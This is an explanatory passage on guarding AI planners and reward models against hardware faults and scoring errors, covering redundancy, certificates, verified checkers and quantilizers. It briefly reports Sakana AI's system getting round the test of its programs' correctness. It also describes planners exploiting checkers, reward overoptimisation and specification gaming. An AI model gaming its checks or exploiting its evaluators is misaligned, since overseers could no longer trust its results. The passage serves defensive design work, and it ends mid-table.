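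Von Neumann called his assumption about failures "unrealistic", because a part may fail more often with some inputs than others, or as it ages. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) also describes the assumption as unrealistic in many situations. One such situation is Chantiel's worst case, in which one particular input triggers the fault.

### When the copies fail together

Repeating a calculation on the same chip does not reveal a persistent defect. In the earlier example of 10,000 machines, one in a thousand of them defective, the chance of a corrupted winner was 61 per cent, and it remains so if each machine checks its own leading plans. If a different machine checks them, a corrupted plan can win only if that machine is also defective and its defect affects the same plan. This lowers the risk to about one in a trillion and takes no more computation than self-checking.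 The estimate assumes defects on different machines are unrelated, which might not be true of chips from the same bad batch.

Another machine of the same model does not help with a fault triggered by certain inputs, such as the Pentium bug, because three flawed Pentiums would all vote for the same wrong quotient. Mechanical systems have the same weakness. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

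The usual remedy is to make the copies different. The most thorough way is to use processors of different designs. A cheaper way, which the commenter suggested to Chantiel, is to build the same program several times, randomly varying low-level details such as where it stores each number in memory. A plan whose evaluation repeatedly accesses a vulnerable row of memory in one build would probably access different rows in another, so the two scores would differ. The commenter said such techniques already exist but are not worth the trouble in most situations.

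Whether this works depends on what the random choices change. If every build sends the same two numbers to a flawed divider, every build gets the same wrong quotient. A build that first multiplied both numbers by 15/16 would get the correct quotient, because the divisor would no longer fall in one of the narrow bands that trigger the Pentium bug.

| Where the second evaluation runs | Transient fault | Persistent defect | Input-triggered fault | Mistake in the code |
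|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chip, same build | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Same chip, different random build | Caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Usually missed |
| Another chip of the same model | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| A chip of a different design | Caught | Caught | Usually caught | Missed |
| A different design, with a separately written program | Caught | Caught | Usually caught | Often caught |

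The last row says "often" because people who work separately can still make the same mistake.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

N-version programming, which means running several separately written programs and taking a vote, dates from 1978. Its supporters usually assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this assumption is reasonable for parts that physically wear out, but less obviously true of design mistakes.

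Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Working separately but from the same specification, the students wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on the same million random tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

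Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 tests with joint failures.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but rounding can make them give different answers in borderline cases. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Programs from both universities had shared faults, as did the program by the most experienced real-time programmer.

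The vote would still have been worthwhile. The average program failed about 702 of the million tests. We calculate from the published counts that a random trio would have had a wrong majority on at most 37 tests on average. That makes the trio about 19 times more reliable than a single program, compared with more than 600 times if the failures had been independent.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They cautioned that their result came from one application and might not extend to others. Their programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

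The experiment shows that separate development does not guarantee independent failures, but it studied mistakes in code and did not measure how often two chip designs share a flaw. Testing is also unlikely to settle whether designs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when a system has to be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify the assumption that its separately written programs fail independently. The re-checking method above has the same problem. Its one-in-a-trillion risk is based on the assumption that two evaluations of the same plan both go wrong once in 10²⁴ tries. At a million tries per second, we would expect to wait about 32 billion years to see this happen once.

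The main practical objection to N-version programming used to be its cost. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people have started experimenting with many versions again. Versions written by the same model may well share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Ensembles of reward models

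When the evaluator is a reward model, it has a further source of error, because training never makes it score answers perfectly. These errors behave like input-triggered faults. Every copy of the trained network overrates the same answers, so running more copies does not help. Researchers have instead tried ensembles of separately trained reward models.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied overoptimisation, which occurs when an answer's score keeps rising while its true quality falls. It used a larger "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality and compared three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty when the scores differ. Almost any ensemble did better than a single model.

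In best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 answers to each question, the researchers saw no overoptimisation when they used the lowest score or the penalty. They did see it when they used the plain average and a quarter of the training labels were wrong. When they used the scores to train a language model, the lowest score and the penalty each reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

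The same choice matters for hardware faults. Suppose three evaluators score Route C. Two return the correct score of 0.1, but a fault makes the third return 999,999,999. The average is over 333 million, so the van takes Route C. The lowest score is still 0.1. A rule that uses the lowest score can overrate a plan only if all three evaluators do, so with independent faults the chance is p³, even smaller than for a majority vote. However, one falsely low score can make the planner reject a good plan.

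An ensemble that works well against training errors may do little against hardware faults. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested an ensemble in which one shared network does most of the computation and three small "heads" each turn its output into a score. This design limited overoptimisation about as well as three complete reward models, using fewer computing resources. But a hardware fault in the shared network could corrupt all three scores at once.

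### Telling a fault from a rounding difference

To catch a fault by comparing two evaluations, we need to know how much they differ when nothing is wrong. Evaluations of the depot's formula usually don't differ at all. Large neural networks are harder to check this way, because the same network can give different outputs for the same input even when the hardware is working properly.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of this to the order in which computers add numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

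A company that runs a language model usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size affects how the chip divides up its sums, so the answer to one user's question can depend on how many other people are using the system. The chip itself behaves consistently. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit.

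These differences are usually tiny, but they can grow in generated text. In *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a language model answered 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches. The two answers to a request were typically the same for the first few hundred words or word fragments, but diverged quickly after the first difference. If a language model writes the plans, two fault-free copies may therefore produce different plans, so disagreement between them is not evidence of a fault. It makes more sense to score the same plan twice and compare the scores.

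One solution is to make the outputs identical. Thinking Machines Lab wrote versions of the main operations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a popular program for running language models, adopted the approach. These operations can be slow. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, SGLang produced 931 fragments of text per second for 11 requests in its normal mode, but only 415 when one request needed a repeatable answer, because all 11 then had to use the slower operations.

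Gond and colleagues propose an alternative that resembles checking only the leader. The model writes at full speed, and the system then recalculates a few dozen fragments at a time under fixed conditions. If a fragment doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. The method is meant for rounding differences, but it would probably also catch a transient fault that changed a word.

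Identical outputs are much harder to get from different kinds of hardware. Thinking Machines Lab notes that its multiplications may give different results on another graphics chip or with another version of the software. This is a problem because we need different hardware to catch an input-triggered fault.

For scores, the simplest answer is to allow a small difference between chips. Suppose the depot accepts a new leader only if two chips of different designs score it within 0.01 of each other. If one score is right, the other is at most 0.01 too high. A fault could then make the planner pick the worse of two nearly tied plans, but it could not make Route C look better than Route A. For a large reward model, the engineers would have to measure how much two healthy chips' scores can differ before choosing the limit.

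## Verifying the evaluation

Scoring a plan on a second chip doubles the work for that plan, and both chips may run code with the same mistake. For some problems, the planner can instead supply a certificate, which is extra data that lets a small program, the checker, confirm the answer without repeating the search. This test is stronger and takes less computation. It also doesn't matter how complicated or unreliable the planner is, provided that the checker works.

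### A certificate for a bicycle load

Suppose the depot also has a courier with a bicycle, which can carry four parcels and 6 kg. Express parcels weigh 1 kg and earn £3 each, and ordinary parcels weigh 3 kg and earn £2. Only three express parcels are waiting. If x is the number of express parcels and y the number of ordinary ones, the problem is:

maximise 3x + 2y, where x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6, x ≤ 3, and neither is negative

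A solver proposes three express parcels and one ordinary one. The checker calculates that the load has four parcels, three of them express, and weighs 6 kg, all within the limits. The load earns 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = £11.

This confirms the score but leaves open whether another load would earn more. To settle that, the solver also supplies one multiplier for each limit: 2, 0 and 1. The checker multiplies each limit by its multiplier and adds up the results:

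2(x + y) + 0(x + 3y) + 1(x) ≤ 2 × 4 + 0 × 6 + 1 × 3

This simplifies to 3x + 2y ≤ 11. The left side is the courier's earnings, so no permitted load can earn more than £11. If a hardware fault made the solver report a score of 999,999,999, a person could show by hand that it was wrong.

The multipliers can be wrong without doing much harm. Suppose a flipped bit turns the 2 into a 4. The sum becomes 5x + 4y ≤ 19, which is still true but only proves that the courier can't earn more than £19. That doesn't match the claimed £11, so the checker rejects the certificate. A fault in the solver, a design flaw in its chip or a bug in its code can leave the depot without a good answer, but a working checker will still reject a bad one.

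The first half of this check matters more for Chantiel's problem, because it stops a bad plan from winning with an inflated score. The multipliers keep the depot from overlooking a better plan, which is usually less important.

### Checking logic and plans

SAT solvers need two kinds of certificate. If a solver finds values for the variables that make its formula true, it lists them, and the checker substitutes them into the formula. If it reports that no such values exist, it has to supply a proof. For example, "a or b" and "a or not b" together imply a, so a formula that also requires "not a" can never be true. Proofs for hard formulas can have millions of steps, but each step follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. Some checkers for these proofs are formally verified, meaning that a computer-checked mathematical proof shows that they accept only valid proofs.

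Classical planners produce a sequence of actions, which serves as its own certificate. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) cites a formally verified validator for such plans, which Abdulaziz and Lammich published in 2018. A validator starts from the description of the initial situation. For each action in the plan, it checks that the action's requirements hold and then updates the situation. At the end, it checks that the goal is met. If a fault deleted "load parcel 7" from the depot's plan, the validator would stop at "unload parcel 7", because the parcel would not be in the van. Checking a ten-step plan takes ten such steps, even if the planner searched billions of alternatives.

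This shows that a plan works, though another plan may have a lower cost. To rule that out, the planner would need a certificate that no such plan exists. Researchers have extended verified checking to more realistic problems. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) covers plans whose actions take time, and *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) covers certificates that a problem with such actions has no plan. The 2022 work on Markov decision processes covers planning when actions have uncertain results and earn rewards, which is closer to Chantiel's AI that maximises expected utility.

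### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

A reward model has no comparable certificate, because nobody knows how to prove that an answer is helpful. But a checker can confirm with little computation that the network did its arithmetic correctly. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a quick check for matrix multiplication in the 1970s.

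Suppose a chip claims that multiplying A by B gives C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. The checker does the following:

1. It picks a list r of n random 0s and 1s.
2. It multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. It multiplies C by r, which gives Cr.
4. It accepts C if A(Br) and Cr are equal.

If C is correct, the two are always equal. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a flipped bit has turned the 50 into 58.

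| Random list r | A(Br) | Cr | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 58) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 101) | Caught |

The chance of missing any error is at most a half. If an entry in C is wrong and every random digit is fixed except the one that multiplies it, switching that digit from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr by the size of the error, so the gap cannot be zero for both values.

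Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications, while multiplying two matrices the ordinary way takes n³. When n is 1,000, the product takes a billion multiplications and 20 rounds of checking take 60 million, or 6 per cent as many. The chance that all 20 rounds miss an error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

Drawing the random numbers from a wider range makes the check less likely to miss an error. According to *VeriML* (2019), which applies the check to neural networks, the chance of a miss is 1/(s + 1) when the checker picks whole numbers from 0 to s. If it picks from 0 to 999,999, one round is about as good as 20 rounds using only 0s and 1s.

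The check also detects many faults that only certain inputs trigger. Because r is random, the check multiplies different numbers each time, so the fault is unlikely to recur in a way that hides the error.

The saving disappears when the network multiplies a matrix by a single list of numbers, as a language model does when it writes one word at a time for one user. *Maverick* (2026) points out that both the calculation and the check then take about n² steps. In *Slalom* (2018), a trusted processor checks the work of a faster untrusted one. Because a trained network's weights do not change, the trusted processor can avoid the n² check by multiplying the weights by a secret random list in advance. Each later check takes about 2n multiplications, or 2,000 instead of a million when n is 1,000.

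### What rounding changes

Freivalds' guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, A(Br) and Cr usually differ slightly even without a fault, because the computer rounds at different points in the two calculations. If n is 1,000 and the entries of A and B average 0.5, a typical entry of Cr is about 125,000. The 32-bit format represents numbers of that size only in steps of about 0.008, and a thousand roundings add to the difference.

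The checker therefore has to allow some difference, and will miss any fault whose effect stays within that allowance. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) uses random numbers from a bell curve and finds that the chance of missing a fault depends on the fault's size and the computer's precision. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes a detection curve with three regions, presumably for errors that the check always misses, sometimes catches and always catches.

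A fault that turns a score into 999,999,999 is easy to catch in the last step of the evaluation, but a small error in an early layer is harder to rule out because later layers may magnify it. Engineers would have to work out how much magnification is possible before they could turn a tolerance for each layer into a tolerance for the final score.

The check can also take longer than the number of multiplications suggests. *Kernel Contracts* measured ten rounds on three kinds of chip and found that the check's running time, relative to that of the product itself, falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. But AI chips are extremely efficient at multiplying large square matrices and less efficient at multiplying the thin ones used in the check, so the check is worthwhile only for larger matrices. Its relative running time was even higher in a 16-bit format common in AI.

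### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Freivalds' check covers one matrix product at a time, and the checker normally needs the matrices. A cryptographic proof of inference can cover a whole run of a neural network, even if the checker doesn't have the weights. Researchers have developed these proofs mainly for customers who query a company's AI model and can't tell which model answered. The same kind of proof could show that the reward model's weights really produce a given score.

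*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks. A commitment is a short fingerprint of a large set of data, such as the weights, so that nobody can change the data later without detection. A lookup argument shows that each use of a complicated function matches an entry in a fixed table. The sumcheck protocol confirms a sum with a huge number of terms, such as those in a matrix product.

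A small example of sumcheck uses g(a, b) = 1 + 2a + 3b + 4ab, where a and b are each 0 or 1. The prover, the program that produces the proof, claims that the four values of g add up to 18.

1. The prover adds up the values over b only and sends the formula 5 + 8a. The checker confirms that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 5 and 13, add up to 18.
2. The checker picks a random number for a, say 7, for which the formula gives 61. The prover sends g(7, b) = 15 + 31b, and the checker confirms that 15 and 46 add up to 61.
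3. The checker picks a random number for b, say 5, and calculates g(7, 5) directly. It gets 170, which matches 15 + 31 × 5.

Now suppose the prover falsely claims a total of 26. The formula 5 + 8a would fail the first step, so the prover would have to send a different one, such as 9 + 8a. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most. If the checker picks at random from billions of numbers, the lines will almost certainly differ at the number it picks, and the prover then has another false claim to defend in the next step. The method saves no work on four terms, but a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds.

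Producing these proofs takes a lot of computing time. In 2025, *DiFR* reported that one general-purpose system took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or word fragment) for a model with 7 billion parameters, and called such methods impractical for production. By November 2026, specialised systems were much faster. The first three rows of the table come from Xia and colleagues, who warn that the reported figures are not directly comparable because hardware, security and input length differ.

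| System | Model | Parameters | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 2.6 | One A100 graphics chip |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 124 million | 2.9 | Ordinary server processor |
| Attestable (company's claim) | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 53 | One H100 graphics chip |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics chip |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 110 | One H100 graphics chip |

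*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that proving 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds, and that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic and industry partners, uses about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds for 1,024 tokens, the longest text the system can handle.

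A planner could keep the added computation small if it required a proof only when a plan scored higher than every earlier plan. In a search of a million plans in random order, about 14 plans do so. If each proof takes as much computation as 50 evaluations, the proofs add the equivalent of about 700 evaluations to the million, or 0.07 per cent.

The proofs need exact arithmetic, so they cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, this version's top-ranked next token matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions. The depot would have to adopt the whole-number version as its specification, because a valid proof for that version does not establish what the original would have scored. *TAO* (2025) keeps the original floating-point model and accepts any result within set rounding limits. If two parties disagree about a result, its procedure narrows the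 dispute to a single operation, which takes little computation to check.

### Verified programs and processors

All these methods rely on the checker, and formal verification can make it much more trustworthy. A formal proof covers every input the specification allows, not only the inputs somebody has tested.

In 2009, Klein, Andronick and colleagues described such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. They proved that its code always follows its specification, assuming that the compiler, hand-written assembly code and hardware were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. But seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still warns that the proof's predictions do not apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory.

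Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) extended the proof into the processor in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*. They designed a simple processor called Silver and connected it to CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. For one example program, which counts words, they proved a single theorem linking the mathematical definition of a word count to the behaviour of the circuit that runs the program, as described in Verilog, a standard language for designing chips. They ran their programs on a field-programmable gate array, the same kind of rewirable chip that Thompson used for his evolved circuit.

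One of those programs was a checker for mathematical proofs, so a verified checker has already run on a verified processor design. Silver took about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiles in two or three seconds. It would be too slow for scoring a trillion plans, but not necessarily for checking a few short certificates.

A proof like this can rule out design mistakes such as the Pentium bug. The missing table entries made the circuit return wrong quotients for some inputs, so no valid proof could have shown that it divided correctly for every input.

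But the proof treats the circuit as ideal digital logic. In Lööw and colleagues' model of Verilog, every wire is either true or false, and the circuit always changes state as its description requires. They also assume that the physical chip and its memory work correctly. A particle strike or a flaw in one particular chip breaks that assumption. So does Rowhammer, in which reading one part of the memory can change another, because this never happens in the model. The unconnected cells that affected the output of Thompson's circuit could not have done so in ideal digital logic.

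The assumptions can also contain mistakes. When Lööw and colleagues tried to prove that Silver met the CakeML compiler's assumptions about hardware, they found that some of those assumptions contradicted one another. Nobody had noticed, although the contradiction was in the compiler's main theorem. A theorem with contradictory assumptions applies to no machine. The mistake was easy to fix, but it was found only because someone tried to satisfy the assumptions with an actual design.

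### Fooling the checker

The checker is a program on a chip, so the regress in Chantiel's argument still applies, but only to a much smaller component. The depot could run its bicycle checker on three slow processors of different designs and take the majority result, or have a clerk do the sums. Neither would be practical for the whole search.

Once a checker is added, the search selects plans that score highly and that the checker accepts, so a powerful planner can succeed by finding plans that the checker wrongly accepts. Sakana AI's system similarly found a way round the test of whether its programs gave correct answers. Even tools built to provide mathematical guarantees can have this weakness. Some tools for verifying neural networks ignored rounding errors, and Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found an efficient way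 to search for inputs on which the guarantees were false.

If the planner searches blindly, adding a checker makes it much less likely that a plan will exploit a fault and be accepted. In an earlier example, a search of a trillion random plans had a 60 per cent chance of hitting a fault that depended on 40 particular bits. Suppose the checker also has a fault that depends on 40 bits, all different from the first 40. A plan must now match both patterns to get past both, and the chance that any of the trillion does so is less than one in a trillion.

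This protection weakens if the planner learns from rejected plans. Once it has found a plan with an enormous score, it can keep the 40 bits that caused the first fault and vary the rest. Finding the second pattern then takes about as long as finding the first. Discarding rejected plans is therefore safer than starting new searches from them.

Certificates add another risk because they can be long and the planner controls their contents. If the program that reads them has a bug, a planner may be able to trigger it more easily with a certificate than with a plan. This is a strong reason to use a formally verified checker, but the correctness proof has to apply to the program that runs. FlashProve has one checker written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and a faster one in C++ for everyday use. Help Net Security reports that the two agreed on every test proof, but that Anthropic does not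 promise that its paper, formal proof and running code all describe the same system.

### Correct scores for the wrong objective

Even a perfect checker can only confirm that H equals S. If the depot's formula gives full marks for delivering parcels to the wrong house, the checker will confirm those marks. The seL4 project similarly warns that its proofs may not capture everything users expect of the system.

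The problem is worse for a reward model, because the trained network is the specification. If the network overrates a misleading answer, a cryptographic proof will show with near certainty that it gave that score, but not that the answer deserved it. Plans also depend on predictions. The bicycle certificate proves that no permitted load earns more than £11, provided the parcels weigh and earn what the depot has recorded. It can't detect a mislabelled parcel.

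Many objectives, such as making the depot's customers as happy as possible, have no specification that a program could check. The depot could train a reward model on past ratings and prove that every step of the model's arithmetic was correct, but it would still have to wait for the customers' reactions to find out whether the score was right.

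## Limiting the harm a wrong score can do

Repeated evaluations and certificates stop most false scores, but some will get through. Designers can prepare for these by limiting what a planner does with a false score.

### Range checks

A check that rejects any score outside the depot's range of 0 to 1 catches 999,999,999 immediately. It also catches both of the single-bit flips that would make the planner choose Route C, because they change that route's score from 0.1 to 1.6 or about 3.4 × 10³⁷.

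But a false score inside the range gets through, such as the 1.0 that one flipped bit can give Route B.

The program should reject an impossible score rather than round it down to the limit. If the program rounded 999,999,999 down to 1, Route C would get a perfect score and still beat Route A.

A limit on scores helps more when a planner weights outcomes by their probabilities. If no outcome can score above 1, an outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance adds at most a billionth to a plan's total, however wrong its score is.

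### Accepting a good enough plan

A satisficing planner accepts any plan that scores above a threshold instead of looking for the highest score. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and one plan in a thousand really reaches it. A planner that tries plans at random and stops at the first one to pass will need about 1,000 evaluations. If one evaluation in a trillion gives a false high score, the chance of stopping at a corrupted plan is about one in a billion. At the same error rate, a planner that scores a trillion plans and keeps the best has a 63 per cent chance of choosing a corrupted one.

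This works only if most of the plans that pass are good. Researchers who oppose AIs that aim for high grades doubt this. If a grader's highest score is 1, some good plans will get a 1, but they expect many bad plans will too. They also think that a plan picked at random from those that pass a high threshold might still tend to involve building a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

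Their objection is strongest for errors in S, which can inflate the scores of a huge number of plans at once. Random hardware faults inflate very few, so satisficing works much better against them. A fault that a family of similar plans can trigger would be somewhere in between.

Another objection is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises this objection when introducing a more precise version of satisficing by Jessica Taylor, a research fellow there.

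### Quantilizers

Taylor's proposal is the quantilizer. It needs a trusted distribution of plans, called the base distribution, which could be based on how likely a sensible person is to choose each plan. The quantilizer then does the following:

1. It ranks the plans by score.
2. It goes down the ranking until the plans' base probabilities add up to q, and discards the rest.
3. It picks one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

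If q is 1, the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it behaves more like a maximiser restricted to plans with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

Suppose the depot's dispatcher picks Route A 50 per cent of the time, Route B 45 per cent and Route C 5 per cent, and the depot uses these frequencies as its base distribution. A fault then gives Route C the highest score.

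| Planner | Average parcels on time, no fault | Chance of Route C after the fault | Average parcels on time after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the dispatcher (q = 1) | 13.6 | 5% | 13.6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 18 | 10% | 16.4 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 18 | 50% | 10 |
| Maximiser | 18 | 100% | 2 |

When q is 0.5, Route C takes up 5 of the top 50 percentage points and Route A fills the other 45, so the quantilizer picks Route C one time in ten.

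The general rule is that a quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof. Let D(a) be the base probability of plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. There are three cases:

- If the plan is entirely within the top fraction q, Q(a) = D(a)/q.
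- If it is entirely below the cut-off, Q(a) = 0.
- If it straddles the cut-off, only part of its base probability counts, so Q(a) is at most D(a)/q.

Adding this up over any set of plans F gives:

Q(F) ≤ D(F)/q

The same step limits expected cost. If c(a) is the harm that plan a would do, and is never negative, then:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most ten times as much harm on average as actions drawn from the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much. According to MIRI, quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit average harm in this way.

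Suppose that a plan with a false score has a base probability of 10⁻⁹. If q is 0.01, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most 10⁻⁹/0.01 = 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. A maximiser that finds the plan is certain to pick it. If the plan would do £1 million of damage, the expected damage per decision is at most 10p for the quantilizer and £1 million for the maximiser.

The proof doesn't assume the scores are correct. A wrong score can move a plan up the ranking, but the three cases are the same for any ranking. Once the plan is at the top, the size of its false score makes no difference.

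The same argument covers random faults. If p is the chance that an evaluation gives a false high score, corrupted plans together have an average base probability of p, and the quantilizer picks one with probability at most p/q. For p = 10⁻¹² and q = 0.01, that limit is one in ten billion. Unlike a maximiser's risk, it doesn't grow with the number of plans the machine scores.

### What the protection costs

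The most obvious drawback is that the method needs a base distribution that people can trust. The one-in-ten-million figure depends on the dangerous plan having a base probability of no more than one in a billion. The depot would need records of about three billion of people's choices, none of them dangerous, to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Treating all possible plans as equally likely would avoid the need for records, but almost all written plans generated this way would be gibberish.

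The limit also reduces performance, because it applies to brilliant plans as well as dangerous ones. If the dispatcher would think of a brilliant plan only once in a billion decisions, the quantilizer will almost never choose it. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. A risk of one in ten million per decision becomes about 10 per cent over a million decisions. If the depot quantilizes each step of a ten-step plan separately with q = 0.5, a bad sequence can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as in the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole plan at once would limit the factor to 2.

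Carey examines what performance a quantilizer can guarantee, rather than how often it picks a given plan. A quantilizer has the best guarantee when its score can exaggerate a plan's true value but not understate it by much. If the score can seriously understate the value, simple imitation or maximisation has a better guarantee. Hardware faults can cause both kinds of error, although an understated score usually does less harm.

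Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games in which the visible score differed from the one that mattered. In *Video Pinball*, for example, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as undesirable. The systems that maximised the visible score did badly on the true one, and the quantilizers beat them in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better in *Hopper*, a simulated movement task, but the quantilizers in the other two games did somewhat worse. All the errors were in how the score was specified, so the experiments did not test hardware faults directly.

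### Building one on fallible hardware

A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes how someone might build a quantilizer today. They would train a policy they believe to be safe, such as a language model, and use it to generate many plans. A reward model would score these plans to estimate the cut-off score, and the system would then generate new plans until one scored above it.

The comment also suggests best-of-n sampling, a simpler method that is almost as good. The system can pick a plan only if it is among the n generated, so the chance of picking any given plan is at most n times that plan's base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The limit disappears if the system has no cap on the number of plans it generates.

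LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a comment in the newsletter of the research group Forethought calls training one an open problem. The sampling is easy, but it is much harder to know that a trained policy gives dangerous plans a low enough probability.

Hardware faults can also corrupt the sampler. If a fault raised the stored cut-off from 0.8 to 1,000, the system would reject every correctly scored plan and accept only one with an enormous false score. It would then behave like the maximiser it was meant to replace. A program that sorts its plans by score and picks a position at random has a similar weakness, because a random number generator stuck at zero would always pick the top plan. Shuffling the list wouldn't help if the shuffle used the same broken generator.

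These faults have to hit a few particular numbers, whereas a maximiser is vulnerable to a false score for any plan it considers. Engineers could protect the cut-off with the repeated calculations described earlier, and have the system stop if too many plans in a row fail.

Alex Altair's 2023 LessWrong post *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* asks whether it would help to discard the highest scores. It would help with Chantiel's fault, because a system that discards the top 0.01 per cent and picks from the rest of the top 1 per cent would never choose a plan of base probability 10⁻⁹ that scored 999,999,999. One reply agreed that this is fine if the worst dangers are at the very top and the task needs only a fairly good plan, such as stacking blocks. Discarding the highest scores would not remove a false score of 0.95 if many correct scores were higher.

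### OpenAI's reversed reward

A sign flip reverses the whole ranking instead of promoting one plan. In the depot, a range check would catch it because a score of −0.9 is impossible. The quantilizer's limit would also hold. With q = 0.5, the depot would take Route C 10 per cent of the time and Route B the rest, delivering an average of 9.2 parcels on time, compared with two for a maximiser.

Range checks are less useful for reward models, whose scores are often centred on zero. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, adjusted theirs to average 0 on the original language model's text, and reversing the sign of every score would leave that average unchanged.

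Ziegler and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, were training the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. Training then maximised:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training writes it, and ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 would have written it. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from natural text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In a related test without the penalty, the model produced strings of repeated words.

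During one training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The paper explains that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The paper doesn't give the faulty formula, but the result makes sense if the first reversal applied to the whole of R, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty's correct sign. The example below uses made-up values, with β = 0.1.

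| Continuation | r | log(π/ρ) | Correct R | Whole of R reversed | Penalty reversed as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 5 | **1.5** | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Offensive | −2 | 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | **1.5** |
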